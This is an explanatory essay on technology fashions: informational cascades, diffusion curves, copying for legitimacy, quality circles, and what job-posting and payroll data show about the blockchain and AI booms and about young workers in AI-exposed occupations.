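An informational cascade is a run of decisions in which each company copies earlier ones and ignores its own evidence. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), people reasonably take earlier choices into account, but end up copying them instead of using what they know themselves. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a version of this idea that is simple enough to work through by hand.

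Suppose companies decide one after another whether to adopt a technology that is either useful or worthless, with equal chances at the start. Each company runs a private trial, which is right two times in three. It can see whether earlier companies adopted, but not their trial results. It adopts if the technology is more likely to be useful than worthless, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

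By Bayes' rule, a company should multiply its odds that the technology is useful by the probability of the new evidence if the technology is useful, divided by the probability of that evidence if the technology is worthless. A good trial result has a probability of 2/3 if the technology is useful and 1/3 if it is worthless, so a good result doubles the odds and a bad one halves them.

1. Company 1 starts from odds of 1 to 1 and does what its trial suggests. Say the result is good, so it adopts.
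2. Company 2 can infer that Company 1 had a good result. If its own is good too, the odds are 4 to 1 and it adopts. If its own is bad, the odds are back to 1 to 1 and it tosses a coin. Say it adopts.
3. Company 3 cannot tell whether Company 2 had a good result or only tossed a coin. Company 2 would adopt with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6 if the technology is useful, and 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 if it is worthless. The ratio is 5/4, so the second adoption raises the odds from 2 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. A bad result of its own halves them to 1.25 to 1, which is a probability of 5/9, or 56%. Company 3 therefore adopts against its own evidence.
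4. Company 4 learns nothing from Company 3, which would have adopted whatever its trial found. It faces the same odds as Company 3 and adopts too, and so does every later company.

After a thousand adoptions the odds are still 2.5 to 1, because only the first two companies' choices contained any information.

Now suppose the technology is worthless. Company 1 gets a misleadingly good result and adopts with probability 1/3. Company 2 then adopts with probability 2/3, so a wrong cascade starts at once with probability 2/9. Both companies decline with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, which starts a correct run of refusals. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, one adopts and the other declines, their results cancel out, and Company 3 is in the same position Company 1 was in. If w is the overall probability of a wrong cascade, then w = 2/9 + (2/9 × w), which gives w = 2/7, or about 29%.

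Watching what other companies adopt barely improves on relying only on your own trial, which would leave you wrong 33% of the time. If 15 companies instead shared their trial results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 9% of the time. Most of the information from the trials never reaches other companies.

Later companies can do slightly worse when the first company is better informed. If Company 1's trial were right 70% of the time, Company 2 would copy Company 1's decision even after a bad result of its own. Everyone else would follow, and they would be wrong 30% of the time instead of 29%. So when a hundred companies follow a famous one in adopting a technology, their decisions may add no evidence that it works.

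Useful technologies can fail in the same way. In the example, there is a 2/7 probability that all the companies end up rejecting a useful technology. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that this may have happened with hybrid corn in Iowa, where farmers between 1928 and 1941 planted the seed an average of nine years after first hearing of it.

### How published results can break a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. Suppose a thousand companies have adopted the technology, and someone then publishes a bad trial result, no more reliable than any company's own. The odds that the technology is worth adopting fall from 2.5 to 1 to 1.25 to 1. The next company still adopts if its own result is good, but a bad result lowers the odds to 0.625 to 1, a probability of 38%, and it declines. Because its choice again depends on its own result, later companies can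 learn from it. If the next two companies both decline, those after them will decline even with good results. In this example, a published trial that was right only 60% of the time would be enough to break the cascade.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how occasionally publishing trial results affects a long run of decisions. If each private trial is right 75% of the time and the technology is useful, the first thousand decisions end in a cascade of adoptions 81% of the time when no results are published. This rises to 86% when an average of one result is published, and to 98% when an average of ten are.

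In a New Mexico village, 84 growers were offered hybrid seed that yielded three times as much corn as the old variety. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. Adoption in 1947 was therefore a misleading measure of the seed's success.

Published results can stop a cascade of adoptions only if they include the bad ones, but a vendor has little reason to publicise a failed trial. The model also assumes that companies never talk to each other, which is too strict. Managers change jobs and meet at conferences, so some bad results spread informally.

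### A curve that rises without a useful product

Market researchers often forecast how a product will spread with an equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. In its simplest yearly form it is

new adopters = (p + q × A/M) × (M − A)

M is the number of companies that will eventually adopt, and A is the number that already have. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the share of the remaining companies that adopt each year independently of earlier adopters, for example because of an advertisement or an internal study. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. If half of the M companies have adopted and q is 0.4, imitation adds 20 percentage points to the share of remaining companies that adopt that year.

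With M = 1,000, p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, the numbers develop as follows.

| Year | New adopters | Of these, through imitation | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 37 | 18 | 85 |
| 5 | 64 | 46 | 198 |
| 7 | 95 | 80 | 372 |
| 9 | 110 | 100 | 588 |
| 11 | 91 | 85 | 784 |
| 13 | 52 | 49 | 908 |

Without imitation, 166 companies would have adopted by year 9 instead of 588. The equation has no term for the technology's usefulness, so two products with the same p and q have the same curve whether or not they work. A useful product may well have a higher p or q, but so may a well-advertised or fashionable one. In this example, about nine in ten of the companies that adopted in year 9 did so because others had. The steep middle part of such a curve is therefore not proof of value, although vendors sometimes present it that way.

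The equation also counts only first adoptions. If every company in the table gave up the technology two years after adopting it, only 216 of the 588 that had adopted it by the end of year 9 would still be using it. A survey of whether companies had ever adopted it would count all 588.

### Copying to look well run

In a cascade, companies copy because they want the right answer. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), explained instead why organisations in the same field grow alike even when this does not make them more efficient. They distinguished three processes:

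- Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as the state or a large customer.
- Mimetic copying happens when managers are unsure what works and imitate organisations that seem successful.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same idea of good practice in the same schools and associations.

An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as properly run, and this can help it raise money or win customers.

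Companies that adopt a technology for legitimacy may not change their minds after a disappointing trial, because they can gain approval whether or not the technology works. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly contrast conformity based on sanctions or a wish to conform, which gets sturdier as more people join, with cascades, which stay fragile however long they last. Copying for legitimacy should therefore continue until the fashion changes, even if the evidence changes first.

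*What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) studied large American companies that reports had linked to popular management techniques (quality programmes, employee empowerment and teams). These companies did not perform better financially, but they were more admired, were rated as more innovative and better managed, and paid their chief executives more. Financial results still matter a great deal to reputation. IBM topped *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies from 1983 to 1986, fell to 354th in 1994 after two years of losses, and had recovered to 37th by 1999.

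Ping Wang of the University of Maryland applied the idea to technology in "Chasing the Hottest IT". *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) summarises the study for managers. He selected 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003 that appeared in *Fortune*'s reputation rankings and had survey data on their technology budgets. He followed eight technologies that had each been fashionable for a time, including data warehouses, e-commerce, ERP and application service providers, which rented out software. For each company, he counted the articles that mentioned both its name and a technology then gaining popularity, and recorded its budget for these technologies.

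| | More press mentions alongside fashionable technology | More investment in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation the next year | up 0.52% for each 1% more mentions | up 0.66 points, on a scale of 1 to 10, for each $1 million |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus the next year | up about 0.27% for each 1% more mentions | up about $45,000 for each $1 million |
| Financial performance | no difference | worse the next year, better by the third |

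Press mentions improved a company's reputation even when it had not invested in the technology. The estimated effect of investment on reputation cannot hold for large sums, since $14 million would then take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top, but its direction agrees with the other results. Chief executives earned more after their companies bought fashionable technology, regardless of how the companies performed, so they had a personal reason to buy it even when shareholders might lose.

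These are correlations, and good business alone may explain why a company attracts more press coverage, spends more on technology and pays its chief executive more. But Wang also found that companies gained no reputation from technologies past their peak in the press. A thriving company should look good whichever technology it buys, so this result favours the fashion explanation.

### The rise and fall of quality circles

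Quality circles are a well-documented case of copying. Large American companies took up these workers' meetings in the early 1980s and mostly dropped them within a few years. In a 1982 New York Stock Exchange survey cited in Lawler and Mohrman's *Quality Circles After the Fad* (1985), 44% of companies with more than 500 employees had quality circles, and nearly three-quarters of those programmes had started after 1980.

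In several companies, the chief executive had seen a television programme or read a magazine article praising quality circles and told the personnel department to start a few. A company could buy a standard package with training included, begin with a handful of groups, and close them down easily. The circles could only make suggestions, so managers gave up no authority.

The features that made the circles easy to adopt also made them easy to abandon. Middle managers, who had to approve the suggestions but had no part in making them, often rejected or ignored them. Many approved ideas went no further because the engineers and maintenance staff had other work. Groups solved the easiest problems first and then ran out. Executives often found that the savings were smaller than the estimates they had used to justify expanding the programme.

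Abrahamson returned to quality circles with Gregory Fairchild in 1999 and studied what people had written about them. The writing was emotional, enthusiastic and largely without argument while the technique was on the rise, and became calmer, more reasoned and more qualified as it declined. They called this "superstitious collective learning" because managers had learned to embrace the technique, and then to drop it, without much sound evidence when most of them were deciding. They also found that the length of the fashion depended on when different groups of promoters started and stopped writing about it, and that its timing depended heavily on events outside the market for management ideas. Abrahamson and Eisenman (2008), in *Employee-management Techniques*, add that criticism of a technique can also spread quickly and lead companies to abandon it, so there can be a bandwagon for dropping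 a technique as well as for adopting it.

Quality circles lasted a long time in Japan, and *Cooperation for Problem-Solving* (2022), a history of the practice there, examines why. Lawler and Mohrman noted that Japanese circles emphasized statistical quality control more, often met in the employees' own time, and operated in companies that usually paid all employees a bonus tied to the firm's results. American companies copied the meetings, which were the visible part, and mostly left out the rest. They may have rejected a version that was never likely to work, so their experience does not show that quality circles were worthless.

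### When copying is the sensible choice

Copying other companies often takes less effort than thinking a decision through, and sometimes gives better results. In the cascade example, a company that follows the others is right 71% of the time, compared with 67% if it trusts its own trial, and it could have saved the cost of the trial. Some technologies also become more valuable as more companies use them. A ledger shared between suppliers is of little use to the only supplier on it, so it is reasonable for a company to wait for its partners to join and then follow them.

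Early adopters may also learn things that late ones have to learn under pressure. Wang found that performance improved by the third year after investment, and that most of the eight technologies became part of how the companies worked after the excitement had passed. These findings are the best evidence for taking fashionable technology seriously, though they come from companies big enough to survive a bad first year. Moser (2011), in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return*, warns that companies that invest too late may have outdated services and lose customers to competitors that moved earlier.

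Fear of being late can justify adopting something that probably won't work. Suppose a failed project costs $1 million, but missing a useful technology costs $3 million in lost business. A company should then adopt if the chance that the technology is useful is above 25%. In the cascade example, the chance is still 33% after a company's own bad trial, so Company 1 adopts regardless of its trial result, and so does every company after it. An outsider can't learn from these adoptions, even the first two, whether the technology works, only that being late looks expensive. It takes two bad results, such as a company's own and a published one, to lower the chance to 20% and stop the company from adopting.

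### What executives say about AI

Surveys suggest that fear of being late matters a great deal in the AI boom. In early 2025 IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives around the world with the research firm Oxford Economics. Of these, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", which suggests that many were moving faster than they thought wise. They reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected.

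In a pure cascade, such poor results should have made companies rely on their own evidence, yet most of the chief executives intended to keep investing. Their plans are more consistent with a fear of being late. In the example above, where a missed opportunity costs three times as much as a failure, a 25% success rate is the break-even point, so continuing to invest may be rational.

Chief executives may also adopt a technology to protect their own jobs. In a 2025 survey of more than 500 of them, which the Harris Poll ran for the AI software company Dataiku, 74% thought they could lose their jobs within two years if they did not deliver measurable gains from AI. This is consistent with companies copying others to look well run, although a board that insists on measurable gains wants more than the press mentions that were enough to raise reputations in Wang's study.

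Both sponsors sell AI and benefit if executives believe that their competitors are hurrying to adopt it. Executives may also be more comfortable admitting that they fear competitors than that they want to impress the board. The surveys are therefore better evidence that companies feel pressure than of what causes the pressure.

The blockchain boom probably came closer to a true cascade. A company could read in the press that its competitors had started blockchain pilots without learning the results, and it had no easy way to find out for itself. Generative AI is easier to try, so companies have better evidence of their own, at least about simple tasks, and are less likely to all follow a few early adopters.

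## How job markets followed each boom

Companies that follow a technology trend often hire for it, and their job postings are public records with a date, a place and sometimes a salary. Economists and job sites use these postings to track a technology's spread from the engineers who develop it to the people who use it at work.

### From patents to job postings

In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) traced more than a thousand technologies in this way. They built their list from the text of patents because a hand-picked list would probably favour famous successes.

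1. They took about three million patents that American inventors had applied for between 1976 and 2014, and collected every two-word phrase that appeared at least twice in a patent. Two words are less ambiguous than one, since "cloud" has an everyday meaning and "cloud computing" does not.
2. They dropped phrases that were already in use before 1970, then kept only those from heavily cited patents. This cut 17 million phrases to 36,563.
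3. They looked up each phrase in Wikipedia. They kept it if the page had sections typical of a technology, such as "applications", and none typical of a problem or a management idea, such as "symptoms" or "strategy".
4. They gave each phrase an "emergence year", when it first reached 100 patents (weighted by citations) and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. Machine learning, for example, emerged in 1994. In the end, 1,899 phrases describing 1,286 technologies qualified.
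5. They searched for these phrases in 321,373 earnings calls from 2002 to 2019 and about 200 million American job postings from 2010 to 2019. About 51 million postings mentioned at least one.

Technologies mentioned in more earnings calls also tended to appear in more job postings. The number of calls mentioning a technology accounted for 57% of the variation in postings (on a logarithmic scale). Mentions in earnings calls are therefore of some use as a guide to hiring, at least for technologies that have already proved themselves.

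The most discussed new technologies began in very few places, 56% of which were in Silicon Valley or the corridor from Boston to Washington. Jobs in these technologies then spread slowly to the rest of the country. At the pace Kalyani and colleagues observed, they would take more than 50 years to spread evenly, though this estimate assumes the pace stays constant well beyond the ten years of job postings they had.

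The first jobs were also mostly in work that normally needs a college degree. Such work made up about 57% of a technology's postings in the year it emerged and still about 50% thirty years later, while only 30% of Americans in the 2015 census survey had a degree. Jobs that involved using the technology, such as selling cinema tickets from a tablet, spread fastest to new places, while research and production jobs stayed near where they had started.

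The economists checked 1,000 postings by hand and found that in 16% of them, the mention of a technology described the company and had nothing to do with the job. The share fell to 4% when they ignored the first and last 50 words of each posting, where employers usually advertise themselves. Most job sites don't make this correction when they count mentions, and fashionable words are especially likely to appear where employers describe themselves as innovative.

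Employers may also never fill the jobs they post, and postings don't show the jobs that a technology destroyed. Mentions of a technology can fall even when it succeeds, because it becomes so common that few employers still ask for experience with it, as happened with electricity.

Blockchain could hardly have made the study's list. A phrase needed five years of growth in patents, and the patent data end in 2014, so it had to take off by about 2009, the year Bitcoin started. The same rule excludes any technology that drew attention for three years and then faded. The study therefore describes how successful technologies spread, and a new buzzword may not become one.

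### Blockchain jobs and the people searching for them

In 2019 the job site Indeed published data on jobs involving bitcoin, cryptocurrency or blockchain. Their share of all postings rose by 1,457% between September 2015 and September 2019, and the share of searches for them rose by 469%, according to the trade publication Ledger Insights. In the last of those years, postings rose by 26% but searches fell by 53%.

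Indeed also reported, in an email that Crypto Craft reproduces, that postings grew 214% and searches 14% in the year to September 2018. Dividing the four-year growth by the growth in the last two years gives the level in September 2017. Both shares start at 100 in the table.

| September | Share of postings | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 100 |
| 2017 | about 390 | about 1,060 |
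| 2018 | about 1,240 | about 1,210 |
| 2019 | about 1,560 | about 570 |

Job seekers responded to the boom before employers did. By September 2017, three months before bitcoin's peak, searches had grown more than tenfold while postings had only quadrupled. Employers caught up over the following year and kept adding postings as searches collapsed. A company has to agree a budget before it can advertise a job, and it may keep hiring for a project it approved during the boom. By September 2019, there were more than two and a half times as many postings per search as a year earlier.

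Deloitte, IBM, Accenture and Cisco were among the most active recruiters, according to Becker's Hospital Review. These are mainly consultants and technology vendors, which were hiring people to sell or build blockchain projects for clients. Their postings show that they expected demand, which is weaker evidence that blockchain was in use than a food company or hospital hiring people to run a working one.

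### Large growth from a tiny base

A growth rate of 1,457% is of little use to a job seeker without the starting level, which can be roughly estimated from two of Indeed's studies. Indeed Hiring Lab (2021), the site's research group, charted the share of postings from January 2019 to July 2021 on a scale that ends at 1,500 per million. The share had risen by 118% since its low in September 2020, so the low was at most about 690 per million. Before the pandemic, the share had been somewhat higher, perhaps 850. If the 2019 study counted similar jobs, the share in September 2015 was at most about 55 per million, or one posting in 18,000.

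Suppose a job site carries a million postings in each of two years. Blockchain postings rise from 55 to 856, an increase of about 1,457%, while nursing postings rise from 30,000 to 31,500, an increase of 5%. A student who looked only at the growth rates would choose blockchain, although nursing added 1,500 postings to blockchain's 801 and had about 37 times as many in the second year.

News reports can also mistake a share of job postings for a count. CoinDesk's *Crypto and Blockchain Jobs Have Increased By 26% Since 2018* correctly describes Indeed's figures as shares per million postings, but Becker's Hospital Review reported that the "number" of jobs had risen by 1,457%. Changes in share and number can differ a lot. If blockchain's share rises by 26% while total postings fall by 30%, the number of blockchain postings falls by about 12%.

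### LinkedIn's top skill of 2020

In January 2020 LinkedIn named blockchain the hard skill that companies needed most, ahead of cloud computing, with artificial intelligence fourth. The Block's *Blockchain ranked highest on LinkedIn's 2020 'top 10 hard skills' list* (2020) reported that blockchain had not been on the previous year's list. It ranked first in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia. Three months earlier, Gartner had described blockchain as sliding into disillusionment.

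Both could be right, because LinkedIn's researchers looked at the skills on members' profiles and at which members were getting hired at the highest rates, rather than counting vacancies, according to Campus Technology's *Blockchain Most In-Demand Hard Skill for 2020* (2020). The ranking was meant to find skills in high demand and limited supply, according to the blog Bits of Blocks.

If 2,000 members list blockchain as a skill and 600 of them find a new job in a year, its hiring rate is 30%. If two million list accounting and 200,000 find one, the rate is 10%. Blockchain would rank higher, even though accountants got more than 300 times as many jobs. The actual ranking fits Indeed's data well, because few people were still looking for blockchain work and those who had the skill faced little competition.

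A high hiring rate also doesn't prove that employers wanted the skill. People who add a new technology to their profile are often programmers already looking for another job, and they might have found one anyway. LinkedIn would have had to compare them with similar programmers without the skill to tell whether it helped.

### Prices, hiring and the 2022 crash

Postings took off again in mid-November 2020, as cryptocurrency prices surged. Indeed Hiring Lab found that both postings and searches had correlations above 0.7 with the prices of bitcoin and ether from September 2020 to July 2021. Two series that rise during the same ten months will usually correlate, whatever the cause. Earlier data suggest that excitement mattered as well as the price level, because searches halved between September 2018 and September 2019 even though bitcoin cost more at the end of that period.

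The mix of jobs was also changing. Software development made up about 30% of the postings in July 2021, and the combined share of finance, marketing, accounting and human resources had nearly doubled in a year, to 16.8%. Indeed Hiring Lab took this as a sign that the industry was maturing. But companies also hire marketers after raising a lot of money in a boom, so it could be a sign of overheating.

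LinkedIn reported that American postings with words such as "bitcoin" or "blockchain" in the job title rose by 395% between 2020 and 2021 (Estrada, 2022, *Hiring for crypto and blockchain jobs is exploding*). Postings in the technology industry as a whole rose by 98%, because employers were recovering from the pandemic. Crypto postings therefore grew about fivefold, but only about 2.5-fold relative to technology postings overall.

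Indeed Hiring Lab had called the effect of a price crash "the big unknown". When prices fell in 2022, Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, first withdrew accepted job offers. In June it dismissed about 1,100 employees, or 18% of its staff, and in January 2023 about 950 more. It had grown from 1,250 employees at the start of 2021 to about 5,000, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, acknowledged that it had hired too quickly. Coinbase earned most of its revenue from trading fees, so it was more exposed to prices than a bank with a blockchain team.

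### AI postings and AI pay

AI hiring started from a much higher base. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, which used data from the labour-market firm Lightcast, 1.8% of American job postings in 2024 asked for at least one AI skill, up from 1.4% in 2023. That is growth of only about 29%, but it added 4,000 AI postings per million, far more than the whole crypto and blockchain share at its peak in Indeed's 2021 data. The AI count includes older skills such as machine learning, so it does not measure the generative AI boom alone.

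Executives still mentioned AI much more often than job postings did. In the last quarter of 2024, nearly half of the S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on their earnings calls, while fewer than one job posting in 50 asked for an AI skill. Companies can use AI widely without hiring specialists, so the gap doesn't prove that the talk was empty.

Postings asking for AI skills also advertised salaries 28% higher on average, or about $18,000 more a year, Lightcast reported in 2025. The consulting firm PwC, using a different method, put the wage premium at 56% that year. Estimates this far apart show that the premium depends heavily on which jobs researchers compare.

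An apparent premium can also arise when the skill doesn't raise pay. Suppose a technology company and an ordinary company each post 100 jobs. The technology company pays $150,000 for every job and mentions AI in 50 postings, while the ordinary company pays $90,000 for every job and mentions it in 10. Postings that mention AI then average $140,000 and the rest about $111,000, even though neither company pays more for AI skills.

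| | Technology company, $150,000 | Ordinary company, $90,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings that mention AI | 50 | 10 | $140,000 |
| Postings that do not | 50 | 90 | about $111,000 |

Job postings that mention AI offer 26% higher pay on average, but the gap may come from the companies that post them rather than from the AI skills. In that case, a worker who took an AI course and stayed at an ordinary company would gain nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing jobs within one occupation, city and company, but they can't remove it entirely, because employers may ask for AI skills mainly in their more senior jobs.

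### The prompt engineer

The AI boom also produced new job titles, most famously "prompt engineer", someone who works out how to phrase instructions so that a language model gives good answers. In early 2023 the AI company Anthropic advertised such a job at up to $335,000 a year, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that searches for "prompt engineer" on Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at between 20 and 30. Even at the peak, only about one search in 7,000 was for the job. Models had become better at interpreting ordinary requests, and employers found it easier to train existing staff than to hire a specialist.

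The job title "prompt engineer" declined, much as blockchain searches fell after 2017, but the work continued. Writing good instructions for a model became a small part of many other jobs, as typing did, so counting postings for "prompt engineer" would miss those jobs.

### Fewer openings for young workers

AI may also reduce hiring, an effect with no real parallel in the blockchain boom. Blockchain's promoters promised to make banks and notaries unnecessary, but nobody seems to have found that it reduced the number of bank clerks.

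The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They used the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to sort occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

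The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. But among the youngest workers, aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three.

The headline figure of 19% comes from comparing these two changes. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, it would be 110 for every 100 in November 2022. It is 89, which is 19% lower. The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and pay hardly changed.

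The gap came mainly from less hiring of young people, not from more of them leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it mostly to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at "codified" knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, which makes up most of what a new graduate offers. Experienced staff also have "tacit" knowledge, learned on the job.

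### What else could explain the gap

Economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. When rates rose in 2022, borrowing became more expensive and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, cut back on hiring. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and it remains when the economists leave out technology companies and computer occupations.

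Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research that finds working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people, presumably because beginners are harder to teach at a distance. Many AI-exposed jobs are office jobs that can be done from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are easy to confuse. The Stanford result holds after controlling for remote work, but that control is only as accurate as the classification of which jobs are remote.

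Education is a harder problem because the gap shrinks when the economists allow for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, and payroll data can't show why. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may mainly replace what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists further reasons for caution. Employment in more and less exposed jobs was already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the exact method. The economists describe their findings as patterns, not as proof that AI caused them.

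Their strongest argument for AI as a cause is that hiring fell most among the youngest workers in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Interest rates might explain a fall in technology hiring, and remote work might explain a fall in the hiring of beginners, but neither easily explains this combination.

### France and Canada

French researchers found a similar pattern in hiring but not in total employment. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of companies' AI use. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29 up to March 2026.

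| People counted | Change in more exposed jobs | Change in less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employees aged 22 to 25 | −11% | +10% |
| France: new permanent contracts, ages 21 to 29 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France: permanent contracts that ended, ages 21 to 29 | −23% | −6% |

The French rows count people joining and leaving companies, while the American row counts everyone employed. Suppose a group of companies used to hire 100 young people a year into exposed jobs and lose 100. If they now hire 72 and lose 77, their young workforce shrinks by only five people a year, but new graduates find 28 fewer openings. Hiring can therefore fall by more than a quarter while the Banque de France finds no clear difference in total employment between companies that use AI intensively and the rest.

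The fall in departures also makes the cause harder to identify. A general slowdown would reduce departures as well as hiring, because people usually stay in their jobs when they fear they won't find another. The effect could be larger in office occupations, where people would otherwise change jobs often. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

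Canada is the main counterexample. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Academica noted that growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. But Mehdi and Frenette pointed out that some of these trends began before generative AI, and that the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States could also be responsible.

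In November 2026, MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported on a newer Statistics Canada study. According to Head Topics' account that month, youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. It finds the harm concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate was above 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants rather than in software, so AI is unlikely to explain most of their difficulties.

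The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly struggle to find work. AI could therefore be doing some harm to Canada's job market that a larger general slowdown hides.

Evidence from smaller countries is closer to the American result. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report found that companies had adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that found that youth employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, particularly software development and customer service, and attributed part of the decline to generative AI.

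There is good evidence that young people in the United States and France now find fewer openings in jobs exposed to AI. There is also reasonable evidence that AI caused some of this decline, though it rests mostly on timing and on which jobs are affected. So far, there is little evidence that AI has reduced the total number of jobs.

Companies' own explanations don't settle how much AI is affecting jobs. Shopify and Duolingo have told managers to consider AI before hiring a person, and PwC's global chairman said AI had led the firm to drop a plan to hire 100,000 people. But Gizmodo also notes accusations that companies have used AI as a scapegoat for layoffs. A company with falling sales has a reason to blame AI for layoffs, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than lost customers. Such claims can make AI's effect on jobs look larger than it is.

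### People who trained for a wave

Training for a fashionable field affects a person's career for much longer than the average hype cycle lasts. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray used French records that link employees to employers. They compared the careers of skilled workers who started in information and communications technology during the boom of the late 1990s with those of similar workers who started in other sectors.

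The technology workers started with wages about 5% higher than the comparison group's, but fifteen years later they earned about 6% less. Hombert and Matray think the main reason is that the technology workers' skills went out of date faster. A programmer who had learned the tools of 1999 had to learn new ones a few years later, while an accountant or mechanical engineer could keep building on existing skills.

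If the 5% lead turned into a 6% deficit at a steady pace, the technology workers would have earned more than the other group until about the seventh year. Over the fifteen years, they would have lost only about 7% of one year's pay in total. Most of the loss would come later, if the deficit lasted for the rest of their careers.

The comparison may be imperfect because a booming industry can attract people who care more about quick money, or hire people it would reject in an ordinary year, and these people might have earned less later in any field. But the result is an average over a large group that included people who chose very successful companies. The technology the group trained for also became part of almost every business, unlike most uses of blockchain.

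John Horton and Prasanna Tambe found a happier outcome in *The Death of a Technical Skill*. Adobe Flash was the standard tool for animation and games on websites until 2010, when Apple made clear it would not support Flash on the iPhone or iPad. Demand for Flash work then fell steeply. Horton and Tambe studied the effects on a large online market for freelancers, where they expected Flash programmers to have to accept lower pay.

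Hourly wages for Flash work did not fall. Flash programmers moved to other kinds of work and new freelancers avoided Flash, so the number of people competing for each remaining job stayed about the same. The programmers who left most readily were younger, less specialised, or had other skills to fall back on.

Both findings can be true. Horton and Tambe measured pay for the remaining Flash jobs, and freelance programmers could see Flash's decline coming and take on other projects within weeks. Hombert and Matray followed people through their careers, including the effort of starting again with new tools. A blockchain programmer who lost a job in 2022 but also knew a common programming language could probably move to other work, much as the Flash programmers did. Someone whose only qualification was a short course in blockchain had fewer options.

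### Students arrive late

Universities respond to a boom more slowly than freelancers because a degree takes about four years. The Computing Research Association, which surveys American university departments, counted about 16,000 new computer science majors in autumn 2000 and about 8,000 in autumn 2007. Students had seen the dot-com crash and chosen other subjects.

The number of graduates kept rising for several years after the crash because students who had enrolled during the boom were still finishing their degrees. American universities awarded about 59,500 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2003–04, when the job market was still weak, and about 38,000 in 2008–09. Smartphones were then becoming popular, and technology companies would soon struggle to find enough programmers. Economists call this pattern a cobweb. Students respond to current wages, then graduate into a market that has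 changed, partly because so many others made the same choice.

Enrolment then grew for more than a decade, and by 2021 universities were awarding more than 100,000 computing degrees a year. Many of these graduates had enrolled when programming looked like the safest choice, and reached the job market just as employers slowed their hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Insee, the French statistics office, found in March 2026 that employment in computing businesses was falling in France and the United States. According to a 2026 policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, unemployment among new American graduates of all subjects was 5.6%.

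Students have started to react again. In an autumn 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 62% of responding departments reported falling undergraduate enrolment in computing. Computer science enrolment across the University of California fell by about 6% that year. The exception was the San Diego campus, which had introduced a separate degree in AI.

If the cobweb pattern repeats, students who avoid computing now could graduate around 2030 into a shortage of programmers. That happened after 2000 because demand for programmers recovered. This time demand may not recover the same way, because the technology attracting students to the field may also do much of the work that beginners used to do. Students who switch to a degree in AI are taking a similar risk to the French workers of the late 1990s, unless the course also teaches them mathematics and programming that will stay useful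 when the tools change.

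## What became of the blockchain projects

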